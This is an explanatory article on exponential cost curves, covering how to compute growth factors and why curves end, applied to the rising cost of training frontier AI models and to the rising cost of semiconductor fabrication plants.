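# What ended or sustained past exponential cost curves, and what that implies for frontier AI scaling

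## What an exponential cost curve is and what can stop one

An exponential cost curve is the path of a cost that multiplies by about the same factor every year. The cost of training frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, has lately followed such a path. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. Chip factories, particle accelerators, power stations, weapons, the Apollo programme and the railways all went through periods of steeply rising cost or investment. Some ended within a few years and others ran for decades, and forecasters look to them for hints about how long AI spending can keep multiplying. Comparing them requires a little arithmetic and a clear distinction between the money spent, what a dollar buys and the resulting performance.

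### Growth factors and doubling times

The growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A cost that rises by 40% a year has a growth factor of 1.4. If the factor holds steady, the quantity always needs the same time to double, however large it has become, and this doubling time follows from the factor:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln (growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Conversely, the annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of one divided by the doubling time in years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Nine months is 0.75 of a year, and 2 to the power of 1/0.75 is about 2.5, so performance grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

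| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 | 2.1 years | 29 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| 3.5 | 6.6 months | 276,000 times |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 9.8 million times |

When growth is slow, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. At 5% a year, this correctly gives about 14 years. At 100% a year, it gives 0.7 years instead of one, so it is too inaccurate for growth as fast as AI's.

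When costs grow exponentially at a steady rate, funders spend about as much in each doubling time as in all the years before it combined. A lender who has financed the growth from the start must therefore about double their total outlay to continue for one more doubling time.

### Spending times price-performance

Price-performance is how much performance a dollar buys. For computers, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines it as the quantity of computing that a given investment makes available. An identity follows directly:

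performance = spending × price-performance

The two terms on the right are multiplied together, so their growth factors multiply too. Suppose a laboratory builds a new machine every year. It spends $10 million on the first and doubles the budget each year, while engineers improve performance per dollar by a factor of 1.5 annually. Each machine then has three times the performance of the last. After five years, the laboratory freezes the budget.

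| | Spending on that year's machine | Performance per dollar (start = 1) | Performance (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 million | 1 | 1 |
| Year 5, budget frozen from here | $320 million | 7.6 | 243 |
| Year 10, after the freeze | $320 million | 58 | 1,845 |
| Year 10, had there been no freeze | $10.2 billion | 58 | 59,049 |

Performance keeps rising after the freeze, more than sevenfold in the second five years, though its doubling time lengthens from under eight months to about twenty. The treasurer would have to cut the budget by a third every year to hold performance flat. Someone who plotted only spending would conclude that growth had ended at year five, although performance was still rising, only more slowly.

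Real figures roughly fit the identity. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the measured factor of 5 a year for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The match is less exact than it looks because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023.

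AI capability depends on algorithms and data as well as compute. Improvements in algorithms and data, which Epoch AI calls software progress, reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Software progress therefore acts as a further multiplier, and Epoch AI's forecasting model projects investment, hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress separately.

The frozen laboratory example assumes that price-performance keeps improving by itself, which is doubtful wherever the spending pays for the improvement. Chip makers fund their next designs from today's sales. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the equivalent point about software in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, so a compute slowdown slows AI progress both directly and because researchers find fewer algorithmic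 improvements. The model rules out by assumption a runaway improvement from software alone, which some would dispute. Still, growth after a freeze would probably be slower than the old price-performance trend suggests.

### Four things that "cost" can mean

The cost of a technology can mean the price of one unit, such as a chip or an aircraft, or the cost of the leading project, meaning the largest or most advanced of its day. It can also mean everything one firm or agency spends in a year, or the total investment of an industry. An industry's total is the number of firms, times the average number of projects per firm, times the average number of units per project, times the average price of a unit.

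Spending can change at one level without changing at another, because any of the counts can change instead. A buyer with a flat budget can pay twice as much per unit by ordering half as many. A firm can double spending on its largest project without spending more overall if it drops smaller ones. An industry can grow tenfold by building ten times as many plants, without any plant becoming more expensive.

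In AI, costs at these levels have grown at very different rates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after inflation, an increase of roughly a fifth each year. It performs about 200 times better, so a dollar buys some 37 times as much performance. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, in large part because the number of chips in them grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Anthropic's compute spending has risen faster still, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Epoch AI reports.

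A firm can grow faster than its industry only by taking a larger share of it, and that share cannot exceed 100%. If a firm buys 1% of an industry's output and quadruples its purchases every year while the industry doubles, its share doubles annually and would reach 100% in under seven years. Well before then, its growth must slow towards the industry's rate. Epoch AI expects something similar for the top AI laboratories, which have been able to expand faster than the world's stock of AI compute because others held most of it. Once the laboratories hold much more of that stock, their growth will depend on total production, in an industry whose capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

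### Why spending must slow, and why the date stays open

The same arithmetic applies to a payer's income. If spending grows faster than the income that pays for it, its share of that income rises every year, and no share can pass 100% for long. The economist Herbert Stein (1997) gave the general rule, which he first stated in the 1980s when discussing the balance-of-payments deficit: "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." He was answering people who thought someone had to act, perhaps immediately, to stop such a thing.

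The time left depends on three numbers:

years left = ln (highest tolerable share ÷ present share) ÷ ln (growth factor of spending ÷ growth factor of income)

If a firm spends 1% of its revenue on machines, doubles that spending every year and increases its revenue by 5% a year, it will be spending all of its revenue on machines after about seven years. If its owners refuse to spend more than 10%, it will reach that limit after about three and a half years. Because spending grows so quickly, a tenfold difference in the assumed limit changes the date by only about three and a half years. These dates hold only while revenue grows at 5%. If the machines earn money and revenue also doubles each year, the share spent on machines stays constant and the formula gives no date, at least until the firm's customers reach similar limits in their own budgets. Outside investors can also fund spending beyond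 what the firm's revenue covers.

Which share to watch depends on who pays. Share of revenue suits a firm that relies on its sales, though it can exceed 100% while investors cover the gap. For a government project, share of the public budget is the better measure, because the project competes with pensions, roads and other research for a budget that grows slowly. Share of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) is the widest measure and can be compared across countries and centuries. But nobody sets a ceiling on a share of GDP, and the figure depends on what statisticians count. For example, Epoch AI measures the American data-centre boom by adding together data-centre construction, networking equipment and computer spending above its earlier trend, so the share would change if it chose a different trend.

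US health spending shows how long a cost can keep rising as a share of GDP. In *The Long-Term Outlook for Health Care Spending*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2007) traced that share from 4.7% in 1960 to 14.9% in 2005. They calculated that it would reach 99% in 2082 if the growth rates of 1975 to 2005 continued. They treated a share above 100% as economically impossible, and their main projection assumed that Americans would demand changes before health spending forced their other consumption to fall. Even that projection, which assumed unchanged federal law and was not meant as a prediction, put the share at 25% in 2025. The *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the agency that runs the main federal health programmes, puts the 2024 share at 18.0%, on a slightly wider definition that includes research and construction. Growth in the share therefore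 slowed much earlier than projected, but it had not stopped after more than sixty years. At the pace of 1960 to 2005, a share takes ninety years to grow tenfold, so two forecasters whose ceilings differ tenfold would disagree by ninety years about when the growth must end.

Forecasters have also erred by expecting exponential growth to end too soon. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, first published in 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that science had grown by five orders of magnitude (five successive tenfold increases) in three centuries. Price calculated that two more would require two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, which is impossible. Price also speculated that growth had perhaps already slowed and was about to stop, in a passage quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*. Yet *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) notes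 that studies since then have confirmed exponential growth, at least in the number of publications.

There is a mathematical reason why such guesses go wrong. Forecasters often model growth that meets a limit as an S-shaped curve, most simply the logistic curve:

growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the present level, k the early growth rate and L the ceiling. When y is 1% of L, the bracket equals 0.99 and the curve is almost indistinguishable from a pure exponential. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) concludes that early data provide a great deal of information about k and almost none about L or the turning point. The paper also constructs curves on which growth is purely exponential until y reaches half the ceiling. Before that point, even perfect measurements fit a low ceiling and one ten times higher equally well.

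Their practical example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues observe that fitted S-curves typically put the turning point close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a bias that would have this effect, in which fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. Noisier data make the bias worse. To predict when growth will end, a forecaster therefore needs information from outside the curve about who is paying and what could make them stop.

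### How curves end and what prolongs them

A cost curve can end in at least seven ways, and more than one may be at work at once.

- The payer refuses. A legislature, a board or a public decides that the next step is not worth what it would displace.
- Lenders withdraw. Meyerson and colleagues remark that even the US government would at some point find no buyers for additional debt.
- Demand disappoints. Builders put up capacity ahead of their customers, the customers do not come or pay too little, and the income that was to fund the next round never arrives.
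- Engineering gains run out. Larger or more advanced units stop being cheaper for what they deliver, which removes the reason to build them.
- The goal is reached, and nobody needs a bigger version.
- Rivals agree to stop. This can work where each side builds mainly because the other does.
- Suppliers cannot provide the inputs, whatever the price. Pilz and colleagues calculated that on past trends the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

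These endings have different consequences. If payers or lenders cap spending, price-performance may keep improving, and performance with it. If engineering gains run out, money may still be available, but each extra dollar buys less than engineers had hoped. A shortage of inputs hurts both sides of the identity, because sellers of the scarce inputs raise their prices. The shortage may be temporary, since money can bring in new supply after a lead time, the interval between deciding to build capacity and first using it. For a gigawatt-scale data centre, the lead time is about two years.

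An exponential cost curve is prolonged mostly by a change in who pays. A growing market raises the payer's income, so spending can rise without taking a larger share of it. Of the ways to prolong a curve, this one can last longest. Outside finance lets a builder spend income it does not yet have, on terms that depend on how confident lenders are that the income will arrive. Public money comes from a government, which has a far larger budget and other motives, such as defence or prestige, but answers to voters.

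Consolidation reduces the number of builders sharing an industry's total spending. If that total is fixed and sixteen builders become eight, each survivor can spend twice as much on its leading project. Going from sixteen builders to one allows four such doublings, after which no further consolidation is possible. Cheaper designs improve price-performance, so engineers reach the next level of performance for less money and the performance curve continues while the cost curve flattens.

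## How fast the cost of training frontier AI has grown

AI developers rarely disclose what a training run cost, so most published figures are outsiders' estimates. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated costs for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at the time. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Over eight years, the central rate gives about 1,100-fold growth. The ends of the interval give 256-fold and 5,000-fold, so the total increase is uncertain by a factor of about twenty.

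### Pricing a training run

Cottier and colleagues started from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and looked up the earliest known price of the chip. Where they had only the price of a bare chip, they multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and again by 1.23 to cover the networking that joins servers into a cluster. Google does not sell its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, so the team estimated their price by averaging an estimate of manufacturing cost with the price of comparable Nvidia chips.

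A cluster is still worth something when a run ends, and the run should bear only part of its price. The team charged it for the value that the chips lost in the meantime. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer hardware improves on it, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after one year. The formula is:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of the run × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

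There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the yearly rate of loss.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips with a list price of $10,000 each. Servers and networking raise the cost to about $20,200 per chip, or $202 million for the cluster. If training begins a year after the chips' release, the value of this hardware has fallen to about $14,600 per chip. Training for 100 days uses 24 million chip-hours. Under the formula, the run costs about $13 million, or about 6% of the cluster's original cost.

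The team added the cost of electricity, which it estimated by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the average share of that power it draws, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price of a kilowatt-hour. Energy averaged 9% of the total, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the server and 17% for networking.

The team's cloud-rental method skips most of these steps and multiplies chip-hours by the price a cloud provider charged to rent that type of chip. Rental prices already include energy and networking, according to the team's summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). This method's estimates are about twice as high on average, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. Yet it gives almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1. If estimates are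 always too high by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected.

The choice of method matters much more when estimating the cost of a single model. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The smaller figure is the better guide to whether a model earns back its cost, while the larger one shows how much money someone had to commit before training could start. Neither includes the data-centre building, the training data or researchers' salaries. Cottier and colleagues also estimated staff costs for four models, which made up 29% to 49% of total development cost once they counted shares given to employees.

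### The rates in November 2026

Epoch AI currently estimates that training cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these account for the roughly fivefold yearly growth in the training compute of frontier language models, but only on average. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Before that, developers who wanted more compute had to increase their spending almost in proportion.

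Over longer periods, price-performance has improved at a similar pace. MIT FutureTech's blog post *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of the same 10^26-operation training run on hardware from different years. The run would have cost about $12 billion on the leading supercomputer of 2012 and costs about $105 million on rented chips in 2026. The cost therefore fell 114-fold in fourteen years, or by a factor of 1.4 a year. The depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used implies a factor of 1.38 a year.

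Multiplying 1.38 by Cottier and colleagues' cost growth of 2.4 gives only 3.3 a year, well short of Epoch AI's figure for compute. Part of the gap probably arises because their depreciation rate is for chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, and leaves out the one-time gains from moving to shorter, less precise numbers. The samples also differ. Cottier and colleagues included models of all kinds from 2016 onwards, while Epoch AI's compute trend covers language models since 2020.

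There is only weak evidence that cost growth sped up from a factor of 2.4 a year to 3.5. When Cottier and colleagues left out the models trained on TPUs, whose prices they knew least well, they got a factor of about 3, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7 that includes the newer figure. But the two rates lead to very different projections. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run at the end of 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion if costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, and $4.4 billion if they grow by 3.5.

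The newest part of the curve is the least well documented. Josh You notes in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on the training compute of closed (proprietary) models are limited after early 2025.

### Machines, chips and company budgets

Training cost is one of several measures of how fast AI is scaling. Others are the size of the largest machines, the industry's total chip output, and a developer's total spending on compute. You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared compute spending at the two leading independent developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

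| What the figure counts | Measured in | Period | Growth factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, frontier models of all kinds | dollars | 2016–2023 | 2.4 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Training cost, current trend | dollars | as of November 2026 | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Hardware in the leading AI supercomputers | dollars | 2019–2025 | 1.9 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | dollars | to 2026 | 4 | You |
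| OpenAI's spending on compute | dollars | to 2026 | 3 | You |
| Largest single data centre | computing capacity | since August 2024 | 3.3 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips sold each quarter | computing capacity | since 2024 | 2.5 | Epoch AI |

Growth in capacity includes the improvement in chips, so it has to be divided by 1.49 to compare it with growth in dollars. After this adjustment, the cost of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year. That is consistent with You's article on frontier labs, which reports that the hyperscalers (the companies that own the largest data centres) have been raising their capital expenditure by 70% a year. The cost of the largest site grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year, close to the 1.9 for supercomputer hardware. Developers' budgets and the cost of a training run grow by a factor of 3 to 4 a year.

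In dollars, then, the leading developers have been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. By You's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In the article's hypothetical example, two developers start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so they hold about 80% within five years.

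The cost of training runs has also grown faster than the cost of the supercomputers they run on, partly because runs last longer. Cottier and colleagues cite training time growing by a factor of 1.2 a year. Multiplying that by the 1.9 for supercomputer hardware gives 2.3, about the rate they found for training costs up to 2023. The more recent rate of 3.5 is higher, perhaps because runs use a larger part of a machine or spread over several sites, or because the samples differ.

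The record cost of a single machine rises unevenly. In June 2022 the most expensive cluster was Frontier, a US government supercomputer with a reported cost of $200 million. Three years later it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI with hardware that Epoch AI estimates cost over $7 billion. Between those two machines, the record grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, far above the 1.9 that Epoch AI gets by fitting a trend to many machines since 2019. Growth in the record may now be slowing. Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the record capacity will grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year at most.

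Company budgets are the broadest measure for a single developer. Anthropic's budget of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. OpenAI's data-centre capacity has also roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to You's article on frontier labs. Each additional gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

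### Experiments and users take most of the compute

AI developers use compute to train the models they release, to run the experiments and other research behind those models, and to serve users (inference). Cottier and colleagues' cost curve covers only the final training run, which is a small part of what a developer spends on compute.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-studied case. Epoch AI took the company's total compute expenses from press reports and separately estimated what it would have cost to train each released model on rented chips. According to AIgazine, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute, of which $2 billion went to inference and $5 billion to research and development. The final training runs took under $0.5 billion, or about 7% of all compute spending, and most of that was for GPT-4.5. The remaining $4.5 billion of research compute paid for experiments, basic research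 and models that OpenAI had not released.

One company in one year is weak evidence, but Epoch AI later found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the stock market. Final training runs accounted for a minority of research compute at both. The public figures for Anthropic separate only research from inference, so they don't show the share spent on final runs. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. By that estimate, research took about 60% of its compute spending, compared with about 70% at OpenAI a year earlier, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, which had few customers to serve.

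These figures cast doubt on the usual allowance for experiments. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, based mainly on models from the early 2020s. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about ten times that of its final runs. The two ratios are not fully comparable, because a company's research also serves later models and some that it never releases. Still, multiplying the cost of a final run by 4 will probably greatly underestimate a developer's research budget.

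The split also means that training runs can grow faster or slower than budgets. A company whose research compute is ten times that of its final runs could in principle make those runs ten times larger without spending more, by giving up its experiments. If runs grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, this reserve would last less than two years. By contrast, OpenAI had raised training compute by around 100 times with each full generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while its spending on compute kept rising. Epoch AI called GPT-5 an exception and expected a return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long."

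### The training runs that were smaller than outsiders thought

A disclosure in December 2026 raised doubts about the curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further remark that many of the models used "considerably less". It also cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning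 is the later stage, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

A training run of 10^26 operations costs surprisingly little for a developer of this size. MIT FutureTech estimates the cost at $105 million, assuming that an H100 chip rents for $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. That is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. It is also less than a tenth of the $1.1 billion that the slower of the two extrapolations from GPT-4 gives for the end of the year, even though rental prices usually overstate what large developers pay.

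The disclosure and Epoch AI's trend could both be right. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. Epoch AI's trend also follows only the five models with the most training compute at any time. If other developers trained larger models, smaller Claude models would drop out of that group and the trend would stay the same. However, the most capable models would then no longer be the ones trained with the most compute, which would change what the trend means.

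Or the estimates for every developer could be too high. If Epoch AI has the compute of the 2020 models right but puts that of the 2026 models at three times its true value, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between those dates instead of 5. With a tenfold error, the factor would be 3.4. Compute would still have grown enormously since 2020 in either case, but nearly all of the error would fall in the last year or two, where a forecaster looks for signs of a slowdown. The disclosure therefore casts much more doubt on claims about the trend's latest direction than on the long-run trend.

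Meanwhile, progress in capability has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Steady growth in compute would not cause this acceleration by itself, but better algorithms or data could, as could a sudden jump in the size of training runs after the pause around GPT-5. We can't tell which it was from OpenAI's losses without knowing how much compute was used for each model.

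### What efficiency does to the budget

Suppose a developer wants the effective scale of its models (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow tenfold each year. If algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, compute must grow fivefold. Chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, so spending must grow about 3.4-fold. If efficiency quadruples each year, compute must grow 2.5-fold and spending 1.7-fold. If efficiency grows 6.7-fold, the developer can meet its target without increasing its training budget.

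The calculation holds the target fixed, and developers may not. Efficiency also makes each dollar worth more, which is a reason to spend more dollars. Economists describe the outcome with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If efficiency makes a given capability cheaper by a factor g, and the elasticity e is constant, then:

new spending = old spending × g^(e − 1)

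If the price halves, so that g is 2, spending falls by about 29% with an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same with an elasticity of 1, and rises by 41% with an elasticity of 1.5. The last case is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI, reporting that more efficient chips and software are cutting the cost of compute, but usage is growing faster than the cost is falling, so total spending is rising.

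The figures for serving users fit that account. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Each unit of hardware therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before, and developers still raised their spending steeply. Efficiency may not have caused the increase in spending, since customers may have wanted the newer models so much that budgets would have risen anyway. Nobody has measured the elasticity.

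The evidence on final training runs leans towards developers substituting better algorithms for compute. Anthropic reached the frontier with runs that were small relative to its budget, and GPT-5 took less training compute than the model before it. But much of the money may have moved to research, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many of the basic ideas behind neural networks date from the 1950s and 1960s, but researchers could not test them at scale, and MIT FutureTech argues that more computing power would have shown them sooner which ones worked. If so, a developer that cut its experiments to save money would also give up some of the efficiency gains that make smaller training runs possible.

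A limit on spending would show up first in the total compute budget, because whoever pays for the final training run also pays for the experiments and the servers. That budget has been growing three- to fourfold a year at the two leading independent developers. The cost of the final run could level off for years while the total budget kept rising.

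## Chip factories, where fewer firms pay for dearer plants

The chips in an AI data centre come from fabrication plants, or fabs, whose cost has risen exponentially for more than fifty years. Rock's law holds that the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore stated the law and credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. Moore's own, better-known law holds that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years.

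In 1995 Moore wrote of the rising cost of fabs, "This is another exponential." The remark, which the engineer Jason Sachs quotes in an essay on EmbeddedRelated, comes from an article in which The Economist predicted that smaller firms would give up first, leaving fewer chip producers.

### Testing Rock's law

A fab cost about $4 million around 1970, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, and a modern one can cost $10 billion to $20 billion or more, according to Nenni's *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*. EmbeddedRelated reports that several fabs built in 1998 cost roughly $1.5 billion each, and that twenty years later the Taiwanese press put the cost of a new plant in Tainan at $19.45 billion. The Tainan plant belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest firm that makes chips to other companies' designs.

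| Period | Start | End | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1998 | $4 million | $1.5 billion | 24% | 3.3 years |
| 1998–2018 | $1.5 billion | $19.45 billion | 13.7% | 5.4 years |
| 1970–2024 | $4 million | $10–20 billion | 16–17% | 4.4–4.8 years |
| 1970–2024, in 2024 dollars | $31 million | $10–20 billion | 11–13% | 5.8–6.5 years |

Over the whole period, the price of a new fab doubled a little more slowly than the Rock's law rate of once every four years, and considerably more slowly after adjusting for inflation. Small differences in doubling time compound over half a century. At the law's rate from 1970, a new fab would have cost about $46 billion in 2024. Price growth was fastest before 1998 and has since fallen below the law's rate.

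These figures are rough because fabs differ in size, and some announced prices cover several buildings. Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production* collects press reports that put a leading-edge fab at $4 billion in 2003, yet Intel announced one for $3 billion in 2005. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a 2025 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives about $20 billion each for two Intel fabs in Arizona and $37 billion for Samsung's project in Texas. Newer plants also process more and larger wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, so part of the extra money paid for extra capacity.

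Writers who cite the law don't always check it against their own numbers. PhoneArena illustrates it with the cost of a fab rising from $5 billion in the early 2010s to $25 billion today, which implies a doubling time of five to six and a half years. It also repeats a forecast of over $50 billion by 2030 from Substrate, a start-up that is developing a cheaper way to make chips and so benefits if people expect current methods to become unaffordable.

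### Why smaller features need dearer plants

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film of material, project a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines implant impurities that change how well the silicon conducts, then heat the wafer to repair the damage from implanting. Nenni reports that early chips needed five to ten masks and dozens of steps, while a leading-edge chip can need 80 or more masks and thousands of steps. A wafer may also be cleaned between steps, 200 times in all.

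More steps mean more machines for the same output. If every wafer has to pass through the patterning machines twice as often, the fab needs twice as many of them. If each machine also costs twice as much, the fab spends four times as much on them. Equipment already made up 80% of the cost of a new fab in 1996, according to an industry estimate that EmbeddedRelated cites. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical $10 billion fab takes three to five years to build and holds 1,200 production tools, each costing millions.

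The most expensive tools are usually those for lithography, the step that projects the pattern. *Lithography Costs*, a chapter in an engineering handbook, found that their prices had risen by an average of 17% a year from the late 1970s until the best exceeded $50 million. *Lithography Costs* thus gives a doubling time of 4.4 years, much like that of the fabs themselves. The physics of light explains why finer patterns need different machines:

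smallest printable feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k depends on the rest of the process. For years the industry used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which divided by a numerical aperture of 1.35 gives 143 nanometres. Engineers printed features much finer than that by exposing the same layer several times with different masks, but each extra exposure added steps.

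Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography cuts the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres. The first commercial EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, which brings the ratio of wavelength to aperture down to 41 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes a thirty-year race that left one supplier, the Dutch company ASML. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. A machine costs around $200 million, according to *The price of independence*, an article from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. ASML's newest machines, called "high-NA", have an aperture of 0.55 and cost over $400 million.

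Buyers can refuse a step like that, at least for a while. TSMC plans to adopt high-NA machines only in 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. Wei gave the date on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, according to Zhang (张), *台积电法说会* (2026, in Chinese). He told an analyst that adopting the machines later than rivals would not put TSMC at a disadvantage. Intel's earlier delay in buying EUV machines proved expensive.

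### Why transistors became cheaper anyway

Moore's original observation, in 1965, was about cost. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, up to the point where defects ruined too many chips, and the most economical number of components was doubling every year. Moore changed this to every two years in 1975. Fabs could therefore double in price without making transistors dearer:

plant cost per transistor = cost of the fab ÷ (wafers it produces × transistors per wafer)

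Under Rock's law, the cost of a fab doubles every four years, while under Moore's law the number of transistors per wafer quadruples. The plant cost per transistor therefore halves, even if the fab produces no more wafers. In 1954 the transistors in a portable radio cost $2.50 each, about $29 in today's money. Nenni compares them with a recent AMD processor whose 9.9 billion transistors cost less than a ten-millionth of a dollar each. By about 2003, rising fab costs had prompted predictions that Moore's law would end. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) answered that the economics behind those costs had made transistors cheaper.

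It is much less clear that transistors are still getting cheaper. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that some people thought the cost per transistor had begun to rise below the 14-nanometre generation, or perhaps as early as 22. Chip makers name each generation, or node, after a length that no longer corresponds to any feature on the chip. More recent gains in density have been small. TSMC started volume production of its N2 node in late 2025 and plans to start on the next full node, A14, in 2028. On its July 2026 earnings call, TSMC put the gain in chip density from N2 to A14 at close to 20% (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Moore's law would multiply density by about 2.8 over three years. If an A14 wafer costs over 20% more than an N2 wafer, each transistor on it will cost more.

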